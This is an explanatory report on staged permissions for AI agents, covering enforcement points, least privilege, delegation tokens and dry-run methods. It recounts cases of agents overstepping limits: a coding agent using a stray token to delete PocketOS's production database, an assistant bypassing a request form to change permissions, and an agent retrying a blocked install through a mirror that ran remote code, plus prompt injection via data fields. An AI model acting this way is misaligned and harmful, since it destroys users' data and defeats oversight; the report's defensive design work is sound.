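# Staged permissions for automated agents, by caller, workflow and target

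## What staged permission is and what it is built from

Staged permission is a way of deciding how much an automated agent may do on its own. The agent first rehearses an action without effects. It then works on real requests while people watch it or approve each action, and it acts alone only after that. Each permission covers only one combination of who asked, what job the agent is doing and what the action would change, and whoever grants it can take it back.

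An agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools. For example, an agent might find and delete unused storage volumes. A storage volume is a virtual disk that a company rents from a cloud provider and pays for even when no server uses it. A scheduler program starts the agent every night, or an engineer asks it for a clean-up in a chat window. It may work in a test account full of throwaway data or in the production account that customers depend on. A wrong deletion in the test account wastes somebody's afternoon, but one in production can destroy the company's customer records, because a volume that no server is using may still hold the only copy of something.

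The caller is the person or program that makes the request, here the engineer or the scheduler. The workflow is the job, and the target is what the action would change. Each combination of the three, called a triple, has its own stage, which is how far an action may go. The same agent can therefore delete volumes unattended in the test account but still need a person's approval in production.

### From answers to actions

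A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it descriptions of some tools (list the volumes, read a volume's history, delete a volume) and wrapping it in an ordinary program. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request to use one of the tools with the details filled in, the program runs the tool and feeds the result back. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer.

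Some calls, such as listing storage volumes, only fetch information. Others, such as deleting a volume, have side effects, meaning they change something outside the conversation. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* draws the same contrast between generative AI, whose output people review and use at their discretion, and agents, which carry out sequences of actions with real consequences. If an agent wrongly reports that a volume is unused, an engineer can check before deleting it, but if the agent makes the same mistake and calls the delete tool itself, the volume is deleted before anyone can check.

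Something close to the running example has already happened. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reproduced much of the account by the founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and set out to fix it by deleting a volume. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deletion. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, the environment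 where developers try things out. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS eventually recovered its data.

Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. The caution is fair, because a model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of the cause. The mechanics of the deletion are better documented. Abdelwahab published the call on Railway's own blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It was one web request carrying a token and the instruction to delete a volume. Tom's Hardware quoted Railway's admission that its API ran such deletions immediately with no undo, while people who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

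### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do, permission is what it may do, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person. At PocketOS, the agent had the capability to compose a correct deletion call. It had permission in the technical sense that the token it found worked, although nobody had meant to grant that permission. It also had autonomy, because the call could delete the volume without a person's approval. Removing any one of these would have saved the database. A better model wouldn't obviously have helped, and might have found the token sooner.

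Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, set out a framework for ExxonMobil that rates every system twice. One rating, from C1 to C5, records what the system is technically able to do, from recognising patterns up to running a whole operation. The other, from A1 to A5, records how much autonomy the company allows it:

- A1: the agent runs only when a person invokes it, on one bounded task.
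- A2: it gives advice, and people do everything that follows from the advice.
- A3: it carries out multi-step work under supervision. Its actions need approval, or a way back, or some other means of limiting harm.
- A4: it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- A5: it makes and executes decisions within policies that people wrote beforehand.

The big step is from A2 to A3, where failures become "actions rather than advice". To assign a level, reviewers first assess capability, which sets the maximum level. They then assess whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

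ExxonMobil holds two of its systems below the level they are capable of. An agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data is capable of C4, but the company holds it at A3 because a badly judged repair can corrupt the data systems downstream. A copilot for oilfield engineers is capable of C3 but stays at A2 because many physical actions in an oilfield are irreversible. For example, equipment of the wrong size can't be removed once it is installed at the bottom of a well. ExxonMobil can later raise or lower either system's A level without reassessing its capability. The two cases show that a large firm can rate the two levels separately in practice and act on the difference. Zheng and colleagues take them as a demonstration that the framework manages risk effectively, which seems too strong, because the cases come from the company that runs the systems and include no count of errors before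 and after.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It grades autonomy by the role left to the user. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent. A consultant gives direction and feedback while the agent does most of the planning and work. An approver steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

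They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act, which depends heavily on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps stopping to ask has high agency and low autonomy. The owners of the volume-deleting agent can therefore adjust either one, by taking the delete tool away or by leaving it in place and requiring a person's approval.

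Staged permission borrows from both frameworks but applies to a smaller unit. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap an agent's autonomy in a given environment. ExxonMobil's levels mostly apply to whole systems, though Zheng and colleagues expect individual workflows to advance separately. A single level for the volume-deleting agent would probably be too strict for the test account or too loose for production.

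### One request through the four stages

Suppose the nightly scheduler calls the agent to delete unused volumes from the production account, and the agent selects one that no server has used for ninety days. What happens next depends on the permission stage.

| Stage | What the agent does | What changes in the world | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Works out the deletion and the result it expects, as a rehearsal | Nothing | Reads the proposed deletion and looks for mistakes |
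| Observation | Handles the scheduler's real request and issues the deletion, which goes into a log and no further | Nothing, apart from the log | Compares the log with what an engineer would have deleted |
| Approval | Proposes the deletion and waits | Nothing until a person accepts; then the volume goes | Accepts or rejects this deletion |
| Live | Issues the deletion | The volume goes at once | Nothing beforehand; can read the log afterwards |

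The observation row shows a shadow run, in which the agent does real work but the system withholds the effects. Observation can also mean testing a new rule by logging what it would have refused while letting the action go ahead. The approval stage requires a person to accept every action, unlike Feng and colleagues' scheme, in which the agent contacts the approver only occasionally.

The agent's own work is nearly the same in all four rows. It looks through the volumes and picks one to delete. The stages differ in what happens next, and something other than the agent has to keep track of which stage it is in.

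### The enforcement point

The enforcement point is a component outside the agent that every action must pass through and that can refuse it. When the agent issues a delete call, the call reaches the enforcement point before the cloud provider. The enforcement point identifies the caller, the running workflow, and the account and volume the call would change, then looks up the stage for that combination. Depending on the stage, it lets the call through, holds it for a person to review, records it without running it, or refuses it. It is ordinary software that applies written rules, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same result.

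Developers can instead write the rule into the agent's prompt, which takes less work. The prompt is the text the model receives before it produces anything, and the system prompt is the standing part that developers write. A line there such as "never delete production volumes" makes the model less likely to call for a deletion, but it doesn't block the call if the model produces it anyway.

In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reported guidance from Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees security products at AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". One way this happens is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a volume's description field could tell the agent to delete everything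 else in the account, and the model can't reliably tell that sentence from a legitimate instruction. Rittenhouse and Johnson want a policy engine to evaluate each tool call based on what it touches and what happens if it goes wrong. AWS sells products of this sort, so its advice isn't disinterested. The argument holds regardless, because a rule in the prompt relies on the same model whose mistakes it is meant to catch.

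PocketOS had such a rule. The agent later quoted its standing instructions as forbidding destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. The model may have disregarded the spirit of the rule, or the rule, read literally, may never have covered the case. An enforcement point that refused volume deletions from that agent would have blocked the deletion either way.

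### Least privilege and complete mediation

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for controlling access to computers shared by many people. (The paper uses "capability" differently from this report, to mean an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use an object.) Staged permission relies mainly on two of the principles.

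Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. The main benefit is that an accident or error can do less damage. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. PocketOS's token clearly broke this principle, because it was meant for web domains but could also access every volume.

Agents make the principle of least privilege harder to apply than it was in 1975. A conventional program's job is fixed when somebody writes it, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can list in advance all the access it will need. Tying permission to a defined workflow partly solves this, because "delete unused volumes" needs far less access than "keep our storage tidy".

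Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder say the checks must cover recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, so the script an engineer uses to restart a failed clean-up has to go through the same checks as the agent. The system also needs a foolproof way of identifying where each request came from. They are wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have ended since. Their warning applies to any scheme in which people expect permission to end when they withdraw it.

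The two principles only work together. Checking every call is little use if the permissions are too broad. Railway's interface evidently accepted the token that came with the fatal call, and because the token covered the entire interface, checking it gave no reason to refuse the call. Narrow permissions also fail if the agent can get around the check. An enforcement point in front of PocketOS's agent would have achieved nothing if the agent could still pick up a stray token and call Railway directly, so the credentials that can delete volumes have to be kept where the agent can't reach them.

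The approval stage also has a forerunner in the 1975 glossary, which defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, so that somebody has occasion to judge whether the access is needed. The paper does not include a schedule for extending trust over time. Least privilege limits an agent to what its job needs. The volume-deleting agent needs to delete volumes, but the principle does not determine whether it should do so unattended in its first week.

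A team that wants to run such an agent must therefore decide what a permission attaches to, since the same deletion can be harmless for one caller in one account and ruinous for another caller elsewhere. It must also decide what evidence justifies moving a triple to a stage with more freedom, and what should send it back. Finally, it must decide whether the enforcement point should let through a request that nobody has ruled on, such as an engineer's request for a clean-up in an account that opened yesterday, or refuse it, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommend.

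## Caller, workflow and target: what a permission is attached to

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described access control as a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, roughly a program or user with its own set of powers. Each column stands for an object, which can be anything that needs protection, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the domain's rights over that object, such as reading, writing or owning it. When a request arrives, the system looks up the cell and refuses the request if the right isn't there. Lampson thought that almost every scheme then in use was a subset of the access matrix.

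In such a table, the volume-deleting agent would have a row, the production account would have a column, and the cell would contain "delete" or not. But the agent's owners may want to allow deletion only when a person accepts each deletion. A plain right can't express that condition, so staged permission puts a stage in the cell. The agent's row is also too broad, because the agent works for several callers on several jobs. Staged permission uses the caller for the row, keeps the target as the column and adds the workflow as a third dimension. The right to delete moves from the cell to the workflow's definition, which lists the operations the job may use.

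Suppose the nightly scheduler starts two jobs in production, one that deletes unused volumes and one that makes backups. If permissions depend only on the caller and target, the scheduler needs the right to delete in production for the clean-up, and the backup job gets the same right. A backup agent that runs short of space is then allowed to delete an old volume to make room. If permissions also depend on the workflow, the backup job has no delete operation to use.

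### The caller

The caller is the person, program or other agent that asked the agent to act. The enforcement point identifies the caller by an authenticated login or credential, such as the engineer's session in the chat tool or the scheduler's credential. It ignores any identity stated in the request, since anyone can type that they are the on-call lead.

Lampson explained this with an example. Process 6389 sends another process the numbers 31, 45 and 9. The operating system puts the sender's number in front, so the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender can't alter its own number, and the number doesn't need to be secret, because knowing it doesn't help anyone pose as process 6389.

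An agent has its own identity, and checking only that identity's permissions is an old mistake. The standard account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

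Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and couldn't indicate which it was using for each file. The code had been correct until someone added the licence. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorise its use. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it.

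A staged permission system looks up each call in a table instead of passing tickets, so every call must include the caller's identity. Otherwise, a contractor with no rights in production could ask the agent in chat to delete some old volumes, and the agent's own credential would be enough to do it. The cloud provider's log would show only the agent's account.

### The workflow

The workflow is the defined job the agent is doing when it asks to act. Somebody writes and registers its definition before any run starts. The definition lists the operations the job may use and where it may use them. The program that starts the run attaches the definition's identifier to the run's credential, where the enforcement point reads it.

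Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes a design like this for the network company Cloudflare. He calls the definition a task template. A template for reconciling accounts, for example, might let the agent read three tables and post to one channel. At the start of a run, the system issues a short-lived credential that records which agent is acting, for whom and on which task. The agent can ask for less than the template allows, but it can't widen the template during the run, and the system denies any action the template doesn't list.

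Asking the agent what it is doing would be a nearly useless check, although a much easier one. An agent that has wrongly decided a volume is unused will sincerely say it is deleting an unused volume.

Written instructions are also an imperfect guide to the agent's actions. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had a sandboxed agent follow the documentation of 39 skills, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs. Of the 144 commands it ran, only two appeared word for word in the documentation. Another 50 were of a type not found among the documented commands. All 50 were general shell commands, so none belonged to a class the researchers consider more dangerous. The result still suggests that registering a definition achieves little unless the enforcement point compares each action with it.

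In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, describes an agent that left its workflow. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. If the tester had been an administrator entitled to change them, a check of the caller and the target would have allowed the change, even though the assistant's job was only to file requests. Vuppala's remedy is to record four things when the user confirms: the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and one permitted action.

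Registering a workflow lets the enforcement point identify which job is running, but it still can't determine whether a particular action serves that job's purpose. For example, a workflow for deleting unused volumes contains a delete operation that would work equally well on a volume in use. The workflow's definition therefore needs a condition that ordinary software can check, such as whether the provider's records show no server attached to the volume in the past ninety days.

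### The target

The target is the system, account or record that the action would change. The enforcement point uses the system's own identifier for the target, because two volumes can share a display name and anyone can rename one. It looks up that identifier in the provider's inventory to find the account and environment. Silverlock adds that the software should freeze the complete request before checking it and then execute that exact version, so that the target can't be swapped between the check and the execution.

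For deletions, the permission's target usually has to be an account or environment, even though each call names a single volume. A volume can be deleted only once, so a permission for one volume would never build up a track record.

The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 shows what happens when nobody checks the target. Crane, the founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while his customers were still without their records. The agent was working in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, and it deleted the production data in nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

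Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with unlimited power. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, lists three kinds of token, which cover an account, a workspace or a project. Project tokens can be narrowed to a single environment. Outside apps can also request specific permissions. He says PocketOS's token had account scope, "the maximum access possible", and concedes that the process for creating it didn't make the right choice obvious.

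Railway seems to have the stronger argument about environments, since a token restricted to staging would presumably not have worked on production. Crane's complaint about operations is harder to dismiss, because the three token types differ in where they apply, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that a customer could create a token that could manage domains but not delete volumes.

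The call that deleted the volume gave its exact identifier, so the request wasn't ambiguous, but no software looked up the identifier before the deletion ran. An enforcement point that looked it up would have found that the volume was in production and that the task had no permission there.

The two accounts also differ on the backups. Crane, relying on Railway's documentation, wrote that they had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies for disaster recovery.

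### When one agent calls another

An engineer often asks a general chat assistant to delete a volume, and the assistant passes the job to the volume-deleting agent. The engineer, the assistant and the agent may hold different permission stages for the same workflow and target.

If only the last party's permission counts, anyone who can reach the volume agent gets its powers. This repeats the mistake at Tymshare. Counting only the first party's permission is also risky. If a senior engineer may delete production volumes without approval, an assistant installed yesterday could do the same whenever she used it.

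The safe rule is to take the lowest stage in the chain. If the engineer and the volume agent are at live and the assistant is at approval, the deletion waits for approval. Adding another party to the chain can lower the minimum but never raise it, so nobody can gain freedom by routing a request through somebody else. Silverlock applies the same logic to sets of permissions. His system allows only what the task template, the person who started the task and the agent all have authority for, then applies any further limits from the resource's owner. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks similarly advises in a commentary for SC Media that agents shouldn't pass their full privileges on to the agents they create.

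Under this rule, one party at a low stage slows down everyone who works through it. If the senior engineer finds the approvals tiresome, the assistant can earn a promotion for this one workflow and target without gaining permissions elsewhere. The rule applies only to parties in the chain. Instructions hidden in a volume's description field aren't a caller, so they don't change the lowest stage.

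Staged permissions work only if the parties' identities are preserved as a request passes between systems. OAuth is a family of standards for giving one program limited access to another through tokens that the receiving system can verify. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies a service that trades one token for another. The new token can use impersonation, which makes the agent's call look like the engineer's own, or delegation, which names the engineer and, in a separate field called "act", the agent acting for her. Staged permissions need delegation because it keeps the two identities distinct. When the assistant passes the job on, the new token can nest the assistant's identity inside the "act" field.

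A second standard, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field that describes the permission in detail, including the actions it allows. A 2022 draft of the standard from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, gives the example of a payment. The field contains the type of permission, the allowed actions (start the payment, check its status, cancel it), the web address where they apply and the amount, 123.50 euros. For the volume agent, the field could name one action, "delete", along with the volume's identifier and its account.

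Together, the two standards can represent the caller, the agent, the action and the target. Neither defines a registered workflow, so a company has to add that itself. As Vuppala points out, the standards also don't determine what the engineer is entitled to delegate.

The rules for long delegation chains are less settled. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Token Exchange permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and validating the path over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a related inconsistency in how different kinds of token represent the acting party. Both are drafts that propose fixes. Until something like those fixes is in general use, a company can apply the lowest-stage rule among its own agents, where it controls every exchange,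 but it would be unwise to rely on a chain that arrives from outside.

A shared chat channel raises a different problem, because two people can be callers at once. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue data and Bob isn't, and the agent has summarised a thread that draws on it. If Bob then asks a question, a full answer leaks the data. Restricting the agent to what both are allowed to see is safe but makes it less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete solution. Restricting the agent to shared permissions causes less trouble for deletions, because the worst result is usually that somebody has to approve a clean-up.

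### Other units, and the price of a finer one

Most published schemes attach permission to something broader than a single combination of caller, workflow and target. The table compares these schemes for a company with three callers (the scheduler, engineers in chat and a monitoring agent), four workflows (deleting, resizing, copying and restoring volumes) and five targets (a test account, a staging account and three production accounts).

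| Unit | Example | Records needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level per agent | ExxonMobil's autonomy levels | 1 | Any difference between test and production |
| One verdict per skill | The ClawHub registry | 4, with one skill per workflow | Who is asking, and where the skill will run |
| One record per resource and action class | The gate built by Taneja and Weber | 15, with three classes: reading, writing and deleting | Who is asking, and for what job |
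| One stage per triple | Staged permission | 60 | What happened before the action |

Setting a single level per agent assumes that an agent deserves about the same freedom in everything it does. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, using a coding agent that tries to write better and better programs. Autonomy helped when the agent was writing the next program. When the agent also directed the search, scores fell and costs rose. When it could influence the judging, its scores were inflated. Ai and colleagues built the system that these results favour, and nothing in the experiment resembles deleting a customer's data. Still, any single level for that agent would have been wrong for at least one of the three decisions.

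ClawHub is a public registry of skills that screens each one before publication and rates it clean, suspicious or malicious. Taneja and Weber found 705 skills that every scanner had passed but whose documentation tells the agent to do something many companies forbid, usually to download a script and run it immediately. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. In a hand check of 100, 92 were correctly identified, and none of those showed signs of malice. The scanners weren't necessarily wrong, because a single verdict per skill can't suit both a two-person startup that might accept such an installer and a bank that prohibits it.

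Taneja and Weber's own gate, made by their company Pheo, sorts each command into one of 33 action classes and keeps a record for each pair of resource and class. An agent can therefore be free to edit documentation in a code repository but still need a person's permission to run shell commands there. This is much closer to a triple of caller, workflow and target, but it leaves out the caller, so requests from the scheduler and from a stranger in chat would share a record.

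The drawback of attaching permissions to triples of caller, workflow and target is the number of records needed. Three callers, four workflows and five targets make 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 triples, each with its own stage and history, and one more production account would add another twelve. If the agents carry out 600 actions a month, that is an average of ten per triple, but real traffic is far less even. The scheduler's clean-up of the test account may have hundreds of clean runs, while the monitoring agent may have to restore a volume in the third production account once a year. That triple will probably never have enough clean runs to justify a promotion. Keeping it at approval seems right to me as a precaution, and takes one person a few minutes a year.

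More records also mean more chances to promote something by luck. Taneja and Weber calculate that if each of 100 records has a 5% chance of being promoted by mistake, about five will be. For 60 triples, the same calculation gives about three mistaken promotions and a 95% chance of at least one.

Most of the table can stay empty. Lampson observed that an access matrix is sparse and that storing every cell is impractical. The monitoring agent, for example, may never need to resize anything. A company can also group resources. It can reasonably treat twenty test accounts full of throwaway data as one target, provided a wrong deletion would do about the same harm in each. Staging and production should be separate targets even when one team owns both, because the harm would differ. Pooling the evidence from several resources would also shorten the wait for promotion, but Taneja and Weber chose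 not to do it because an agent that behaved well on one resource would then gain freedom on another.

### Harm that no single action contains

A stage lookup uses only the caller, workflow, target and proposed action as inputs, however finely permissions are divided. The same request therefore gets the same answer regardless of what happened earlier. If an action is harmless after one sequence of events and disastrous after another, the rule must be wrong in one of the two cases.

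Taneja and Weber found this limit when they tested their gate on rewritten versions of dangerous commands. The gate reliably recognised a command that downloads a script and runs it in one step. When they used separate commands to download the script, make it executable and run it, the gate missed all three cases they tried. Better patterns wouldn't fix this, because none of the commands is dangerous by itself.

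Another example is deleting storage volumes and their snapshots, which are saved copies. It is safe to delete an old snapshot while the volume exists, or an unused volume while a snapshot exists. But if one nightly job deletes the snapshots and another deletes the volume, the data is lost, even if each job has a long record of deletions that reviewers judged correct. Checking for another copy before every deletion would prevent this, but someone first has to foresee that the two jobs could together delete every copy.

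In Silverlock's design, permissions depend partly on what has already happened in the run. Certain events, such as reading protected data, remove permissions until the run ends. In his example, once a finance agent reads a payment processor's report, it can no longer contact the processor's support desk. The system therefore blocks a later attempt, prompted by hidden text in a ledger, to send the account history there. This works within one run, but the next scheduled job starts without those restrictions, so the snapshot job and the volume job could together still destroy the data.

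## Dry runs: rehearsing an action without its effects

A dry run of the nightly clean-up lists the volumes the agent would delete and forecasts what the account would contain afterwards, without changing anything.

People use "dry run" for quite different arrangements. Amazon's call for deleting a cloud volume has a dry-run option that only checks whether the caller has permission, not what damage the deletion would do. The value of a dry run depends on what holds the effect back and how much of the real system is running at the time. The four common ways to hold it back are computing a plan, changing a private copy, using real tools in a sandbox, and having a model imitate the tools.

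### Computed plans

Terraform manages cloud resources using a file in which an engineer describes the servers and volumes that should exist. Its plan command reads what exists now, compares it with the file and prints what Terraform would create, change or destroy. Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of servers, has a server-side dry run that tests more of the real system. The server checks the request as it would a real one, fills in default values and returns the result, but doesn't save it.

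For the volume-deleting agent, a computed plan could work like this:

1. The scheduler starts the agent, which reads the production inventory and selects three volumes.
2. The agent issues three delete calls. This triple is at the dry-run stage, so the enforcement point doesn't forward them to the provider.
3. The enforcement point checks each call against the workflow's rules, including whether the provider's records show a server attached in the past ninety days.
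4. A planning program subtracts the three volumes from the account's contents and prints the difference.
5. An engineer reads the difference and looks for a volume that shouldn't be on the list.

The forecast in step 4 includes only the effects of deletion that the planning program's developers knew about. If the provider deletes a volume's backups along with the volume, and nobody wrote that into the program, the plan will show the three volumes as deleted but their backups as still in place.

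### Private copies

A private copy lets the change happen somewhere that doesn't count. Software then compares the copy before and after.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. A trigger, a rule stored in the database, then adds a notification that nobody approved. The database reports success, and a check of the agent's request would find nothing wrong. The researchers' system, EffectMatch, runs the update inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. It lists everything the update changed, finds the notification and cancels both changes.

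They compared EffectMatch with rules that only inspect the request, using three public database tasks. The rules refused all nine writes that were openly unapproved. The researchers then left the request unchanged and used triggers to add a write, lose a row or alter a value. The rules allowed all 27 of these faulty runs, and EffectMatch rejected them all. Since the researchers built the system and chose the faults, the perfect score is weak evidence of how often it would fail in a company's own database, but the test does show why a request can look right when its result is wrong.

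The volume agent could rehearse on a private copy as follows:

1. Software copies the production account's records (volumes, attachments, snapshots and backups) into a simulator.
2. The agent gets its usual tools, but they read and write the simulator.
3. The agent deletes one volume. The simulator removes it and, following the provider's rules, removes its four backups too.
4. The agent lists the volumes to confirm the deletion, finds this one gone and moves on to the next.
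5. Software compares the records and reports one missing volume and four missing backups. An engineer sees that the job would destroy more than she intended.
6. Software discards the copy.

EffectMatch can also save the copy when the changes match what the application approved, so it can control live actions. In a rehearsal, the software discards the copy whatever the comparison shows.

The simulator is necessary because a cloud provider usually can't keep a deletion uncommitted for inspection. Zhang and colleagues put such services in a separate class, where software can restrict the request beforehand and examine the evidence afterwards, but can't undo the effects. A simulator can still miss the same things as a plan, because somebody has to build the provider's rules into it. A real database has the advantage that its triggers fire even if nobody remembered them.

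Even a cancelled transaction can have effects. EffectMatch locks the tables it is monitoring until it saves or cancels the change, so other programs may have to wait. Some databases also assign serial numbers that they don't reclaim when a transaction is cancelled. Neither effect matters much in a rehearsal that lasts a second, but a production table should not stay locked while the rehearsal waits for an engineer.

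### Sandboxes and imitated tools

A sandbox is an isolated machine or account in which the tools really work. The volume agent would delete real volumes, but only ones created for the purpose. It would therefore encounter real error messages, real delays and the odd formats in which a provider returns its data.

A sandbox can still give misleading results if its software differs from that on the machine where the agent would normally run. Taneja and Weber ran their agent experiments in a fresh Linux container without the software that builds up on a working laptop. Seven skills tried to use Homebrew, an installer common on Macs. In one case the installation failed, and the agent worked out that it was on Linux, then fetched code from the internet and ran it. It might not have taken that risk on a Mac. The container could also have prevented a risky installation that would have worked on a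 laptop, and the researchers couldn't determine which effect was larger.

A language model can also stand in for the tools. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, sent each tool call to a model that wrote a plausible response. Researchers didn't have to build a sandbox for every tool, and they could test rare and dangerous situations with little effort. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified could really happen. This method is useful for finding the kinds of mistakes an agent might make, but it can't justify a permission in a particular production account, because the model invents the volumes in its responses.

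### What a clean dry run establishes

A good dry run can show that an action is well formed, meaning that the volume identifier exists, the call has all its required fields, and the provider would accept it.

A dry run can also show the scope of an action. An engineer who expected about a dozen deletions and sees 300 has found a problem before anything is deleted. This is probably most of a plan's value, since a person can spot a wrong account name or an absurd total much faster than she can check the agent's reasoning.

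Finally, a dry run can show which rule would match, because the enforcement point should give the same answer in rehearsal as in live execution when the rules and records are the same. Taneja and Weber checked part of this for their own gate by classifying 200 commands under two different histories, and they got the same classes every time. But classifications changed between releases of the software because three updates had introduced false alarms, so a team should repeat its dry runs after upgrading the enforcement point.

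### The world changes before the action runs

A plan describes the account as it was when the software read it. Security engineers use the term "time of check to time of use" for the general problem in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as though it still held.

Suppose the agent makes a plan on Friday night to delete unattached volumes. On Saturday an engineer attaches one of the volumes to a server, copies customer records onto it and detaches it. When the deletion runs on Monday night, the volume is unattached again, but it now holds data that exists nowhere else. Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if its record of the resources has changed since the plan was made. The engineer's work didn't change that record, so Terraform would accept the old plan.

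The risk grows with the length of the list and the wait. Suppose one in every thousand unused volumes comes back into use each day. If the agent lists 200 volumes and the deletions run three days later, the chance that at least one is back in use is 1 − 0.999<sup>600</sup>, or about 45%. If they run an hour later, it is below 1%. The daily rate is invented, but any steady rate gives a strong reason to keep plans short-lived.

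Approvals become outdated in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, the company may block the vendor after someone has approved the payment. EffectMatch ties each approval to the state of the records and to a single execution, so blocking the vendor voids the approval. The rehearsal can't enforce this, because it requires another check when the action's changes are saved, which is part of controlling live execution.

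### Later steps depend on results that never happened

Agents work in steps, and each step depends on the response to the last. If the enforcement point withholds a request to delete a volume, the provider doesn't send a response. If the dry run returns nothing, the agent may give up or start investigating its tools. If it returns an invented success, the agent will still find the volume when it lists what exists. Running the agent against a private copy avoids this contradiction because the agent reads from the same copy it has changed.

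Taneja and Weber, whose company sells the gate they were testing, ran into this problem when they repeated one of their own experiments. They wanted to know how often an agent would try an action that the gate never allows unattended, such as running code straight from the internet. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the documentation for a skill that had passed the ClawHub registry's screening, told it to install the skill and confirm that it worked, and allowed it at most four turns.

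| | Skills in which the agent tried a forbidden action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier run | 4 of 54 | 7.4% |
| Later run, with permitted commands executed in a container | 23 of 53 | 43.4% |

The researchers first ran a pilot with execution switched off. It reproduced the earlier pattern, in which the agent spent its turns finding out whether its tools worked and never reached the installation step. In the later run, the agent made 23 attempts, and the gate stopped them all. A team that relied on the pilot would have greatly underestimated how likely the agent was to attempt something dangerous.

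Taneja and Weber think execution was the main cause, but they had also changed the sampling. The later run took only one skill from each publisher and required every skill's documentation to include an action that can never become unattended. They also hadn't kept the program that produced the earlier figure. The difference is too large to be luck (p = 1.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>), but the effect of execution can't be separated from that of the sampling changes. The pilot is the best evidence that execution mattered, because it shows the mechanism at work. The 43.4% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 58%, and comes from one model with one prompt.

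The forbidden commands never ran, even in the later run, which executed only the ordinary commands leading up to them. This suggests a better design for a dry run of a long job, in which the agent actually carries out the harmless steps in a sandbox and only the steps with serious consequences are withheld. The volume agent would get real listings, real error messages and perhaps real snapshots of test volumes, but its deletions would not run.

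In one of the 23 cases, the agent first tried to install the skill in an ordinary way, and the gate held the attempt for review. The agent then tried to install it through a third-party mirror, in a form that fetched and ran remote code, and the gate blocked that attempt. A rehearsal that ended after one command would have recorded only the ordinary attempt.

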